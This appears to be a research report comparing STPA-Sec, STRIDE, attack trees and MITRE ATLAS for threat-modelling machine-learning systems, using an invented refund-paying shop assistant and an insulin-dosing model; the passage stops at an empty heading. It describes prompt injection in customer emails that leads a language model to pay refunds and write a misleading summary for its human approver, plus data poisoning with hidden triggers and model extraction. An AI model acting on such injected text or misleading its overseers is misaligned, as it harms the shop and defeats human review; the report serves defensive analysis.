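# STPA-Sec compared with STRIDE, attack trees and threat catalogues on machine-learning systems

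## The four methods and what each asks of the analyst

Threat modelling is the practice of working out how someone could attack a system, preferably while its designers can still change it easily. The analyst describes the system, works through the description with a set of prompts, and writes down the possible attacks. *Threat Modeling* (Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues, 2018) describes twelve methods without recommending any one above the rest. This report compares four approaches. STPA-Sec comes from safety engineering and starts from the losses that a system's owners cannot accept. STRIDE, developed at Microsoft, is a checklist of six kinds of threat. Attack trees break an attacker's goal into smaller goals. Threat catalogues are published lists of known attacks, and MITRE ATLAS is a prominent one for AI systems.

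For systems that contain machine learning, the choice between the four methods depends on which finds the most attacks whose harm comes from several parts acting together, which finds attacks on a single part that the others miss, and how many hours of work each takes. Nobody appears to have published a study that applies STPA-Sec and the other three to the same machine-learning system and reports both the findings and the hours, so the comparison has to rely on indirect evidence.

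### A system with a learned component

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data. In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, a set of slides from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) name three ways in which such components differ from ordinary programs. Learned components take raw, high-dimensional inputs, such as camera images, instead of structured fields. They hold knowledge in a statistical model instead of explicit logic, and they get that knowledge from data instead of a programmer's rules. These differences give attackers targets that a conventional program does not have.

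One invented example illustrates all four methods. An online shop uses a large language model to answer customers' emails. The model can look up orders and pay refunds through a payment tool. A second model, a classifier that the shop trained on past claims, scores each claim for fraud. A human supervisor must approve any refund above a set limit, and bases the decision on a summary that the language model writes.

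Five attacks on learned components recur in this literature. An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered to make the model err, such as a doctored photograph of "damaged" goods that earns a low fraud score. An adversarial patch is the physical version, a printed pattern that causes a vision model to misclassify whatever carries it. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts corrupted examples into the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. Model extraction means querying a model many times and using its answers to build a copy. Model inversion means using a model's outputs to infer information about its training data, such as details of past customers. In prompt injection, the attacker plants text that a language model treats as instructions, either directly in the attacker's own message or indirectly in a document or web page that the model reads.

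### STPA-Sec

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in complex systems. It treats safety as a matter of control. Someone or something controls each process, and losses occur when that control goes wrong, which can happen without any part breaking. The *STPA Handbook* contrasts this with the traditional approach of splitting a system into parts and examining each in isolation. *Systems Thinking for Safety and Security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) extended the idea to security. STPA-Sec keeps STPA's steps and adds deliberate attacks to the causes the analyst looks for at the end.

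Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020) set out the steps in *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*. The analyst first lists the losses, meaning whatever the stakeholders value and find it unacceptable to lose. For the shop, these might be its money and its customers' privacy. The analyst then identifies the hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. One example is "the shop pays out on an invalid claim". (Yu and colleagues call these vulnerabilities, since vulnerabilities lead to security incidents as hazards lead to accidents. Walsh and colleagues keep the word hazard.) Finally, the analyst negates each hazard to get a constraint, a condition that the system has to meet, such as "the shop must not pay out on an invalid claim". The analyst can do all of this before a technical design exists.

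The second step is to draw a control structure, which shows who or what controls what, with commands on the downward arrows and feedback on the upward ones. In the shop, the supervisor is above the language model, and the language model is above the payment tool. Approvals and payment orders are commands, while summaries and payment confirmations are feedback. The analyst includes people in the same way as software. Each controller also has some representation of the process it controls, and a bad command often comes from a representation that no longer matches the facts.

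Next the analyst uses four prompts to check every downward arrow for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in some context. Giving the command may be unsafe (the model orders a refund on an invalid claim). Withholding it may also be unsafe (a customer with a valid claim never gets paid). The timing or order may be wrong, as when the model pays before the goods come back. Or the command may go on too long or stop too soon, as when the model keeps sending part-payments after the customer has received the full sum.

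In the last step, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how the losses could come about. In some, a controller issues an unsafe command; in others, it issues a safe command that the system carries out badly or not at all. The analyst considers the attacker only at this step. Someone may have altered the order record so that the model wrongly treats the goods as returned, or the email may have contained instructions to the model. The supervisor may also have reviewed the refund but seen only a summary by the model that the email had already manipulated, in which case the approval step adds very little. The analyst then inverts each scenario to get a more detailed constraint, such as a rule that the supervisor must see the original email, and gives these constraints to the designers.

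Most of this is quite mechanical. Ten commands in the drawing give forty combinations of command and prompt, and the analyst can trace every entry back to a loss. But Yu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation, by Schmittner, Ma and Puschner, which found that the original STPA-Sec offers little guidance on scenarios with an intentional cause. An analyst who has never heard of prompt injection will identify "the model orders a refund on an invalid claim" but may then list only a software bug as the cause. The analysis is complete when each unsafe control action has its scenarios, but the analyst must judge how many are enough.

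### STRIDE

According to Shevchenko and colleagues, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg invented STRIDE in 1999 and Microsoft adopted it in 2002. The analyst starts with a data-flow diagram, which shows a system's outside parties, processes, data stores and data flows. The diagram usually also marks trust boundaries, where data passes from a less trusted zone into a more trusted one. The analyst then examines the diagram using six prompts, whose initials spell STRIDE. In the per-element variant, a chart shows which prompts apply to each kind of element. The last column below gives the usual version of that chart.

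| Threat | Property it violates | What the attacker does | Elements to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Pretends to be someone or something else | Outside parties, processes |
| Tampering | Integrity | Changes data on disk, in memory or on the network | Processes, data flows, data stores |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denies having done something | Outside parties, processes, data stores that hold logs |
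| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Gets information to someone with no right to it | Processes, data flows, data stores |
| Denial of service | Availability | Exhausts the resources that a service needs | Processes, data flows, data stores |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Does something without permission to do it | Processes |

Suppose the shop's diagram has two outside parties (customer and supervisor), three processes (language model, classifier, payment tool), two data stores (orders and training data) and eleven flows between them. Leaving logs aside, a rough count from the chart gives 4 + 18 + 6 + 33 = 61 questions. Most have dull answers, and the list grows with every box and arrow. Shevchenko and colleagues call this growth the main problem with the method.

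In the per-interaction variant, the analyst takes an origin, a destination and what passes between them (for example, a customer, the language model and an email) and considers which of the six threats could arise at that point. This keeps some context that the per-element chart omits, since an email from a stranger and a database lookup are both "data flows" but are open to different attacks.

Either way, the analyst stops when every element or every crossing has its answers. The output is a list of threats with possible countermeasures, and the analyst has to rank the threats by some other means. The analysis also depends on a complete diagram. If whoever drew the shop left out the training data, because training happened last year on another server, no cell in the chart will lead to data poisoning. Shevchenko and colleagues say that STRIDE's success in general depends on the accuracy of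 the diagrams, and they add that a data-flow diagram cannot represent architectural decisions about security.

The six categories also come from conventional software and fit learned components only loosely. A hidden instruction in an email could be classed as tampering (with the prompt), spoofing (of the shop's own instructions) or elevation of privilege, and several teams have adapted STRIDE's prompts to machine learning for reasons like this. Beyer (2026), in *TRACE*, raises the deeper objection that STRIDE covers actors who do what they lack permission to do, but largely leaves out actors who do harm with permission they have. The shop's language model is allowed to pay refunds, so when it pays the wrong person, it breaks no access rule and the payment tool works correctly. Beyer is arguing for his own method, which is a reason for some caution, but this objection follows from the definitions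 in the table and does not depend on his alternative.

### Attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) gives the standard description of the method. The root of the tree is the attacker's goal. The analyst lists the ways of achieving it, then the ways of achieving each of those, and continues until the actions are concrete enough to judge. Children of an OR node are alternatives, while children of an AND node are steps the attacker must all complete. The article's first example is opening a safe. Attackers can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or make sure it is installed badly. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which is an AND node because the attacker has to listen in and also get the owner to say the numbers aloud.

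The analyst can then put values on the leaves and calculate upwards. For yes-or-no values, an OR node is possible if any child is possible, and an AND node only if all of them are. For costs the rules are

$$c_{\text{OR}} = \min_i c_i, \qquad c_{\text{AND}} = \sum_i c_i,$$

where the $c_i$ are the costs of the children. A rational attacker picks the cheapest alternative but has to pay for every necessary step. In Schneier's safe the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, at 20,000 dollars. Suppose the owner pays that person better, and the bribe rises to 80,000. The cost of the whole attack rises only to 60,000, because at that point it is cheaper to hire thugs and threaten. This is the most useful thing about the arithmetic. A defence is worth no more than the distance to the next-cheapest attack, however good it looks on its own branch.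 (The costs are the attacker's, of course, and have nothing to do with the hours that the analysis takes.)

Schneier's larger example is PGP, a program for encrypting email. The tree shows so many easier routes to the message (a program that records keystrokes, a hidden camera, a weak passphrase) that the length of the encryption key, which people worried about, hardly matters. An analyst can therefore extend an attack tree well beyond a single component. A tree for the goal "get a refund without a valid claim" would include the classifier, the email, the supervisor and the order record. The standard tree has no notation for timing or feedback. An AND node shows that the attacker needs both steps, but not which comes first or what the system does in between.

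Attack trees give the analyst little guidance. The analyst identifies the possible goals, tries to think of every attack on each, works down the tree, and hands it to a colleague who adds more. Schneier allows several months for this. There is no list for checking whether a branch is complete. Shevchenko and colleagues note that the method assumes a high level of security expertise and gives no guidelines for assessing subgoals. Beyer describes attack trees as a tool for depth rather than discovery, because the analyst must already have identified the goal. That seems right about the root but a bit harsh about the rest of the tree, since an analyst did discover something by building the PGP tree.

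The analyst can store the finished tree in a library. Someone who later analyses a computer system that includes PGP can attach the existing PGP tree as a branch and needs only the value at its root. None of the other methods makes reuse as easy. This could matter a good deal when comparing effort, because the second analysis may take far less work than the first.

### MITRE ATLAS

With a threat catalogue, the analyst starts from attacks that other people have collected and checks which of them apply. ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a catalogue from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It follows the structure of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Its top level consists of tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, from reconnaissance to the final damage. Each tactic contains techniques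 for achieving it, and some techniques are divided into sub-techniques. *SoK* (2026), a systematisation of prompt-injection attacks, lists direct, indirect and triggered prompt injection as sub-techniques in ATLAS, and gives the poisoning of an AI agent's context separate entries for its memory and its conversation thread. ATLAS also includes case studies, which show how techniques were combined in a real incident or a researcher's demonstration, and mitigations, which are measures defenders can take against a technique.

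The catalogue has grown fast. The first edition under the ATLAS name came out in June 2021. Counts for that edition come from MITRE's release notes (2021), and later figures come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the security company Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* and the training company EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026).

| Date | Version | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies | Source |
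|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 2.0.0 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 | MITRE |
| September 2025 | 5.0.0 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 | MITRE |
| November 2025 | 5.1.0 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 | Vectra AI |
| August 2026 | none given | 16 | 170, probably including sub-techniques | – | 57 | EC-Council |

The 170 in the last row almost certainly counts both techniques and sub-techniques, since the two came to 140 in November 2025. Vectra AI also mentions a version 5.4.0 from February 2026. Version numbers now date quickly because MITRE has moved to monthly releases (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). Cunningham and Dotter count more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one collaboration with industry, in which attacks on language models and AI agents were a major theme. An ATLAS analysis from autumn 2025 therefore uses a rather different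 list from one done in autumn 2026.

To use the catalogue, the analyst filters the matrix of tactics and techniques by type of system, then judges whether an attacker could carry out each remaining technique against the system being analysed. This doesn't require a diagram, but without one the judgement is mostly guesswork. Since version 5.0.0, each technique has had a maturity level. "Feasible" means that it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" that someone has shown it on a real system in a test, and "realized" that actual attackers have used it. The analyst stops at the end of the list, with a set of applicable techniques and general mitigations for them. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), which turns ATLAS entries into automatic checks, needs a separate specification to connect each mitigation to evidence an inspector could examine.

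Beyer does not count ATT&CK as a design-stage method, because it describes how known adversaries behave but not what a particular system has to protect. The same objection applies in part to ATLAS, which has no entry about the shop's supervisor and the summary on the screen. But an analyst with no background in machine learning will find data poisoning and prompt injection in ATLAS within minutes, which is not certain with any of the other three methods.

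### System-level scenarios and component attacks

A system-level scenario is an attack that causes harm through the interaction of several parts, including people, even if each part works as designed. A component attack exploits a weakness in one part, such as a model, a software library or a communication channel. Walsh and colleagues describe one of each in an analysis of surveillance drones that guard a military base. In the component attack, intruders wear adversarial patches so that the vision model fails to detect them and the drone raises no alarm. In the system-level scenario, they create ambiguous signatures elsewhere. The drone leaves its route to investigate, because its designers made it investigate anything ambiguous, and the intruders walk in behind it. No part has malfunctioned, and a better vision model would not obviously help.

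Security testing of generative AI has tended towards the first kind. Walsh and colleagues cite earlier work at their institute (Sinha, 2025), which found that such testing focused on the model, neglected the system around it, and made little connection to real-world harm.

Many attacks fall between the two. In the shop example, suppose a customer hides an instruction in an email. The language model follows it and writes a reassuring summary, the supervisor approves, and the payment goes out. One could call this a component attack, because the model can't tell text it should act on from text it should only read. But the loss also depends on the payment tool, the approval rule and a supervisor who sees only the summary. The same weakness in a model that could only draft replies would cost the shop far less.

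The definition depends on whether each part works as designed, which is hard to determine for a language model. If the model was designed to follow only the shop's instructions, it has failed, and this is a component attack with a system-level consequence. If it was designed to respond to whatever text it receives, which is arguably closer to what the shop bought, nothing has failed and the scenario is system-level. Two careful analysts could therefore classify it differently, and prompt injection is common enough in AI agents that their choice could change any count of system-level findings.

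### What one would expect

The way each method is built suggests where it should do well, but the evidence has to test this. STPA-Sec ought to do better on interactions, because its diagram includes people, commands and feedback, its prompts include timing, and it can identify losses that occur without any broken part. Catalogues ought to do better on known techniques, because the analyst does not need to think of them. STRIDE should be thorough on conventional parts such as databases and network links. The performance of attack trees is the hardest to predict, because it depends so much on who builds them.

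STPA-Sec will probably do badly on model extraction and model inversion. Yu and colleagues report that it can overlook confidentiality, and data exchange that isn't directly connected to the control of a process, and both attacks seem to fit that description. An attacker who copies the shop's fraud classifier by querying it doesn't cause anyone to issue a wrong command, so an analyst searching for unsafe control actions may miss the theft. The analyst can guard against this by listing sensitive information among the losses, as Walsh and colleagues did for the drones, but it is still unclear whether the later steps would then produce useful results.

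The theory covers effort in less detail. The work in STRIDE grows with the size of the diagram. In STPA-Sec it grows with the number of commands, plus however long the analyst spends on scenarios. Work on an attack tree continues until people run out of ideas. A first pass through a threat catalogue takes about the same effort for a small system as for a large one, though it gets longer with every release of the catalogue.

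## One insulin-dosing system analysed by all four methods

A small worked example helps to test these expectations. It shows where in each analysis an attack turns up and what the analyst must already know to find it. The example is only an illustration and cannot settle which method is better, because one person chose the system, drew the diagrams and knew most of the attacks beforehand.

The example adapts a system described in *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) that manages blood glucose for people with diabetes. A glucose meter takes a reading about every five minutes and sends it to an app on the patient's phone. The app passes the readings to a machine-learning model in the cloud, which predicts how much insulin the patient needs and returns the dose to the phone. The app either forwards the dose to an automatic insulin pump or displays it for the patient to inject by hand.

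The version analysed here always uses the pump and has a few invented features. A cloud store holds past readings and doses, and the company retrains the model on this data every month. The app sounds an alarm when the readings jump. The patient can press a button to cancel a dose or pause the pump. Too much insulin can kill the patient within hours, while too little usually causes harm more slowly.

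An insulin pump controlled by a machine-learning model, with no person approving each dose, was slightly ahead of the market when Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) wrote *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*. They report that the automated insulin systems then on sale did not use machine learning, though some ran predictive algorithms that might soon adopt it. The FDA-cleared product d-Nav does use machine learning, but the patient or a caregiver still sets the pump.

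### Fifty STRIDE prompts

The data-flow diagram has one outside party (the patient), four processes (meter, app, dosing model and pump), one data store (the history) and seven flows. The flows run from meter to app, app to store, store to model, model to app, app to pump, app to patient and patient to app. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues at Microsoft set out the per-element chart in *Uncover Security Design Flaws Using The STRIDE Approach*. Applying it here gives 2 prompts for the patient, 24 for the processes, 3 for the data store and 21 for the flows, for a total of 50.

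That number depends on the analyst's choices. The history store is partly a log of doses, and Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?* adds repudiation for such stores, so 51 is also defensible. How the diagram is drawn matters more. The company that writes the dosing software may well not make the meter or the pump, and it could reasonably draw both as outside parties, which would remove four prompts from each and leave 42. One of the removed prompts is tampering with the meter itself, although Hallajiyan and colleagues mention electromagnetic interference with meters and pumps as a possible weakness.

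Most of the fifty answers are dull (could the pump deny having pumped?). The ten below are the most telling.

| Element | Threat | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Spoofing | Someone with the patient's phone cancels a dose that the patient needs |
| Patient | Repudiation | After an injury, the patient denies having cancelled a dose |
| Meter | Spoofing | Another device poses as the meter and sends its own readings |
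| Meter to app | Tampering | An attacker within radio range raises the readings |
| Meter to app | Denial of service | An attacker floods the link, and readings stop or arrive late |
| History store | Tampering | An intruder rewrites past readings |
| Dosing model | Information disclosure | An intruder reads patient data from the model's memory |
| App | Elevation of privilege | Another program on the phone gains the right to send pump commands |
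| App to pump | Tampering | An attacker changes the dose on its way to the pump |
| App to patient | Denial of service | The alarm does not reach the patient |

This is a good list for the conventional parts, and an analyst could write it without knowing anything about machine learning. The tampering entry for the meter's link matches a published attack. When Mitra and colleagues searched the literature for weaknesses in another glucose-monitoring product, they found a paper in which an attacker breaks into the radio link of a similar system and alters the readings at mealtimes, so that the system recommends the wrong dose. For d-Nav, they found possible weaknesses in a compatible meter, three network links and the phone's operating system. All of these parts are boxes or arrows of the kind that STRIDE covers.

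The flow from the store to the model is harder to assess, because both ends are in the company's cloud, inside one trust boundary. Hernan and colleagues describe a disagreement about such flows. A strict theorist would ignore them, since the designers trust everything inside the boundary, while a practitioner would reply that anything can fail. They recommend spending effort in proportion to exposure. Altered histories reach the model through this flow at retraining, but an analyst who followed that advice would put it near the bottom of the list. Applying the tampering prompt to the store does produce the threat "an intruder rewrites past readings". But an analyst who doesn't know that the model learns from those readings will probably record only a wrong dose for one patient, when the actual consequence could be a worse model for everybody.

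Weaknesses in the model itself are even harder to find with STRIDE. Adam Shostack, who co-wrote the Microsoft article, discusses perturbation attacks, a kind of adversarial input, in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog. One example is noise that makes a normal X-ray appear abnormal. He would not generally expect a STRIDE analysis to uncover such attacks unless the analysts had special training. He also points out that the attacker still has to get the doctored X-ray into the clinic's files, which is ordinary tampering. Similarly, analysts of the insulin system could easily list "an attacker raises the readings", but listing "an attacker makes several small, plausible changes that the model turns into a large overdose" requires some idea of how learned models fail.

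### Eight STPA-Sec prompts

Suppose the analyst lists one loss, the patient's injury or death, and two hazards, that the patient gets too much insulin or too little. The control structure contains two commands: the model's dose order, which the app relays to the pump, and the patient's override of the model, which also goes through the app. The model and the patient both depend on the meter's readings for feedback. Each command can be unsafe in four ways, which gives the analyst eight prompts.

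| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Lasts too long or too short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver dose | No dose while glucose is high | A dose while glucose is low; too large a dose; too small a dose | A second dose before the first has taken effect | Does not apply |
| Patient override | The patient lets an excessive dose go ahead | The patient cancels a dose they need | The patient cancels after the pump has delivered | The hold continues after glucose has risen; the hold ends before glucose has recovered |

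The *STPA Handbook* explains the unevenness. Its fourth prompt applies only to commands that last for some time, so it covers a hold on the pump, which lasts until someone lifts it, but not a dose, which is a single order. Any prompt may yield no entries, one or several. If a command includes an amount, the analyst considers too much and too little separately. The eight prompts therefore give ten unsafe control actions.

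STPA-Sec has eight prompts to STRIDE's fifty, but most of its work comes afterwards. The *Handbook* gives four general reasons for an unsafe command: the controller fails physically, its decision procedure is flawed, it receives an unsafe instruction from another controller, or its representation of the process is wrong. Ten entries with up to four reasons each make up to forty starting points. A safe command can also go wrong on its way to the process or in the process itself, which adds two more for each of the two commands. The total of up to forty-four is close to STRIDE's fifty, and each starting point may need a short causal account where STRIDE needs a line in a table.

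The comparison also changes when the system grows. d-Nav has software for a physician as well as for the patient. If the example included a physician who could set dose limits, with one data flow in each direction between the physician and the app, STRIDE would add eight prompts, two for the physician and six for the flows. STPA-Sec would add one command and four prompts, plus any scenarios that follow from them.

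The entry "a dose while glucose is low" shows what the scenarios add. An attacker intercepts the radio link and replaces a low reading with a high one, and the model calculates a dose to match the false reading. The STRIDE table already covers this as a tampering threat. But the control structure shows that the meter's reading also goes to the patient. A patient who checks the phone before going to bed will see a high reading and a dose that fits it, and will have no reason to press cancel. The designers included the override to catch the model's mistakes, but it fails here because the patient relies on the same false reading as the model. Tracing the dose and cancel commands back to their feedback makes this fairly obvious. The resulting constraint is that the patient needs a second source of information before a large dose, such as a finger-prick test on a separate meter.

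The other entry is "a second dose before the first has taken effect". At noon the patient's glucose is high after a meal, and the model correctly orders a dose. An attacker then starts flooding the radio link, so each reading arrives forty minutes late. The app records when a reading arrives, not when the meter took it. By one o'clock the patient's glucose has fallen a long way, but the newest reading in the store dates from 12:20, and eight later ones are still delayed. The 12:20 reading is high, so the model orders more insulin.

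Nobody has altered any data in this scenario. Every reading is genuine, the model gives the correct dose for the glucose level in the store, and the pump delivers exactly what the model ordered. The patient can't correct the error, because the app shows the same old reading as if it were new. One could call the missing time check a fault in the app, and then it would be a component weakness after all. Still, the app does what its designers intended, and the problem appears only when one considers the link, the store and the model together. (A model that kept track of the insulin already in the patient's body would order less, which is one possible safeguard. Another is to refuse any dose that depends on a reading more than ten minutes old.)

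An analyst can find this scenario without much imagination, because the *Handbook* lists late feedback as a cause of unsafe commands. In its main example, which covers an aircraft's automatic brakes, a denial-of-service attack delays the wheel-speed signal, and the brake controller does not register that the aircraft has landed.

STPA-Sec is less likely to find data poisoning. The *Handbook* has the analyst consider whether an adversary could have introduced a flaw into a controller's decision procedure. An analyst who knows that a learned model gets this procedure from its training data will identify the monthly retraining as a point of attack, but one who doesn't may write only "a hacker changes the program". The analyst could make this attack easier to find by drawing the company's training team as a controller above the model, with "update the model" as a third command.

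### An attack tree for an overdose

The root of the tree is "the patient receives an overdose". The costs are invented and in arbitrary units.

- The patient receives an overdose (OR): 5
  - Forge readings without setting off the alarm (AND): 5
    - Forge a high reading: 3
    - Suppress the alarm: 2
  - Alter the pump command: 6
  - Poison the retraining data: 9

By the cost rules from Schneier, the value at the root is

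$$\min(3 + 2,\ 6,\ 9) = 5.$$

The cheapest path is to forge a reading and suppress the alarm. Suppose the company protects the meter's link, raising the cost of forging a reading to 8. The cost of the first branch rises to 10, but the cost of the whole attack rises only to 6, because an attacker can use the pump command instead. Protecting one radio link without the other therefore adds very little to the cost of the attack. None of the other three methods gives the company this information.

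The answer also depends on who is attacking. Schneier recommends combining the tree with knowledge about likely attackers. If both the meter and the pump communicate by short-range radio, an attacker in another country may be unable to use either of the first two branches. That would leave only the poisoned data, at a cost of 9, which is the one attack on the list specific to machine learning.

These costs assume that the tree is right, which the arithmetic can't check. The AND node assumes that a forged reading sets off the alarm, but the alarm responds to sudden jumps. An attacker who raises the readings slowly doesn't need to suppress it, so the true cost is 3. The branches may not be independent either, because someone who forges a patient's readings for weeks also changes the data the company uses for retraining. If the company trains a separate model for each patient, the forgery could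 also poison that model at almost no extra cost, and 9 would be too high.

The tree omits the delayed readings. An analyst who thought of them could add them as a fourth branch, which would change the value at the root if the delay cost less than 5. Some attacks fall outside this tree because the attacker has a different goal. Withholding insulin, learning a patient's medical history and copying the dosing model each need a separate tree.

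### A pass through ATLAS

An analyst can discard much of ATLAS. The dosing model takes numbers and returns a number, so prompt injection and most techniques against language models and agents don't apply. Those techniques are a major theme of the recent additions that Cunningham and Dotter describe, so the catalogue's growth is less useful for a system like this one than an analyst might assume from the totals.

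The rest mostly concerns the model and its data. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, reproduces the ATLAS definitions. Its entry *Evade AI Model* describes an attacker crafting data that prevents a model from correctly identifying what the data contains. This definition is written for classifiers, such as malware detectors. For the dosing model, the equivalent is a run of readings that each look normal but together push the dose up. This is the perturbation attack that Shostack doubts an untrained STRIDE analyst would find.

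Threat catalogues describe data poisoning in more detail than the other three methods do. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data* covers changes to the data or its labels, including weaknesses that stay hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. In the insulin system, a rare pattern of readings could trigger the model to order far too much insulin, and routine accuracy tests might well miss this. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison AI Model* also covers direct changes to the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and attacks whose effect may be limited to certain categories. One group of patients could get bad doses while average performance looks fine.

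The MITRE ATLAS data file also lists poisoned training data as something attackers leave behind to keep their foothold in a system after restarts and password changes. Even if the company discovers the forged readings and secures the radio link, the forgeries will still be in the history store, and next month's retraining will use them unless someone removes them.

ATLAS is also the only one of the four that names the attacks on privacy. MITRE D3FEND's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* covers model inversion, model extraction and attacks that reveal whether a given person's record was in the training data. Even that could do harm here, since anyone in the training data presumably has diabetes. The analyst must still judge whether each technique would work. Inversion, in MITRE D3FEND's *Invert AI Model*, exploits the confidence scores that a model returns with its answers, and a model that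 returns only a dose does not provide them. That is not enough reason to rule the technique out, though, because Hallajiyan and colleagues list model inversion as a possible weakness of d-Nav.

The pass produces little about the rest of the system. Altering the pump command involves no learned component, so it belongs in a catalogue of ordinary attacks. ATLAS has an entry for flooding an AI service with requests, but that attack targets the model's availability, and in the delayed-readings scenario the model is available throughout. The pass also goes out of date faster than the STRIDE table because, as Microsoft notes, the threats to a given diagram stay the same as long as the design does.

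### Which attacks each method leads to

The table below uses three labels. "Prompted" means the method's own prompts, applied to this system, lead the analyst to the attack even if the analyst has never heard of it. "If known" means the attack fits somewhere in the analysis, but the analyst has to supply it. "Left out" means the analysis has no place for the attack, given the losses, goals and techniques chosen above.

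| Attack | STRIDE | STPA-Sec | Attack tree | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged readings cause an overdose | Prompted | Prompted | If known | If known |
| An attacker alters the pump command | Prompted | Prompted | If known | Left out |
| Delayed readings cause an overdose | If known | Prompted | If known | Left out |
| The patient trusts a forged reading and does not cancel | If known | Prompted | If known | Left out |
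| The patient denies having cancelled a dose | Prompted | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Poisoned retraining data | If known | If known | If known | Prompted |
| Plausible readings that mislead the model | If known | If known | If known | Prompted |
| Model inversion or extraction | If known | Left out | Left out | Prompted |

Adding up the columns would be a mistake. The rows are a selection, and three more attacks on databases and network links would put STRIDE in front. The attack-tree column also looks worse than it should. A tree has no list of prompts, so nothing can earn the first label, although breaking down a goal does help people to think. (In this tree, "forge a reading" leads naturally to the question of what would stop the forger, and so to the alarm.)

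Some cells are debatable, and two deserve a proper test. One is the "if known" entry for STRIDE on delayed readings. Readings pass through three flows on their way to the model, and Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* says that every flow is open to denial of service, whether or not the team cares about it. The analyst therefore considers the loss of readings three times. Each time, the obvious conclusion is that no readings means no doses, so the patient gets too little insulin. To identify the risk of an overdose, the analyst must find out that the model keeps using the last reading it has.

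STRIDE allows that extra step but does little to encourage it. Hernan and colleagues mention that one threat can lead to another, then advise readers not to get too caught up in tracing the consequences. That advice is sensible for the sales database in their article, but in the insulin system all the harm lies in the consequences. They also concede that threats often appear only when someone combines systems, because the combination breaks an assumption that one of the parts relied on. The delayed readings fit this description well, because the dosing model depends on current data and nothing in the meter guarantees it. The problem is likely to be common in medicine because patients and clinics often connect devices from several manufacturers after buying them, as Hallajiyan and colleagues point out. A good STRIDE analyst could certainly find this attack, but the chart covers only about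 half of the reasoning needed.

The other cell, which marks model inversion as "left out" for STPA-Sec, depends entirely on the decision to list only injury and death as losses. An analyst could also list the loss of sensitive information, which is among the *Handbook*'s examples, and then add a hazard such as "the system reveals a patient's data to outsiders". The analyst would then find eavesdropping on the radio link almost automatically, because the *Handbook* calls for checking whether an adversary could intercept each command and each piece of feedback.

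Model inversion is harder to derive, because no patient gets a wrong dose and the pump may not be involved at all. The nearest unsafe control action is "the model returns a dose to someone who is not the patient". The analyst still has to know that enough of these doses can reveal something about the people in the training data. Listing the loss therefore changes the cell from "left out" to "if known". This makes STPA-Sec as good as STRIDE with its information-disclosure prompt, but not as good as ATLAS, which names and defines the attack.

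The analyst's choice of scope can also exclude attacks that STPA-Sec would otherwise lead them to consider. Hallajiyan and colleagues built a tool that partly automates STPA-Sec for medical devices and limited it to attacks that feed false data to the model. Its filter discards any software vulnerability that only discloses information or only denies service. It would probably discard a flaw that let an attacker delay the readings without changing them, even though the delay can lead to the same overdose.

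## How findings from different methods can be counted and compared

The insulin example gave fifty STRIDE prompts and eight STPA-Sec prompts, but neither number measures how many attacks an analyst would find. Counts from finished analyses have the same problem, because a STRIDE entry, an unsafe control action, a leaf in an attack tree and an ATLAS technique are different units.

The methods count the same attack differently. If an attacker forges glucose readings and silences the alarm, a STRIDE analyst could record three entries: spoofing the meter, tampering with its radio link, and denial of service on the alarm. The attack tree represents the attack as two leaves, and STPA-Sec places it under one unsafe control action, "a dose while glucose is low". That unsafe control action also covers an altered history and a poisoned model, so counts from one method cannot be converted to counts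 from another at a fixed ratio.

*ThreatForest* (2026) describes a tool that generates attack trees with language models and links them to catalogued techniques. One run produced 84 threat statements, 100 attack trees and 1,683 links. The links outnumbered the threat statements by twenty to one, but a panel of automated raters gave them by far the lowest scores, between 0.23 and 0.35, compared with 0.63 for the threat statements.

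Totals can differ widely even within one method. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had teams of master's students apply STRIDE to a digital publishing system. The teams used a shortcut called reduction, writing a threat down once even if it applied to several similar elements, and averaged about 60 applicable threats per team. Going through every element separately would have given an average of 214.

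A fair comparison requires converting all findings to one unit. The best candidate is the attack scenario, in which an attacker does something at a particular point and a particular loss follows. Someone must then decide when two scenarios are the same. If a STRIDE analyst writes "an attacker floods the meter's link" and an STPA-Sec analyst writes "delayed readings lead to an overdose", a lenient judge would match them, but a strict one would object that the STRIDE entry doesn't mention an overdose.

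Automatic matching still requires someone to decide when two findings count as the same. *AegisShield* (2025), which generates threats with a language model, counts a generated threat as close to an expert's if their similarity score is at least 0.7. The threats that passed had average scores of only 0.724 to 0.766, so a slightly stricter threshold would probably have excluded many of them. Usability researchers have the same difficulty when they compare lists of faults in websites and software. Only one study in MeasuringU's review, *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, defined when two descriptions referred to the same problem.

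### The measures

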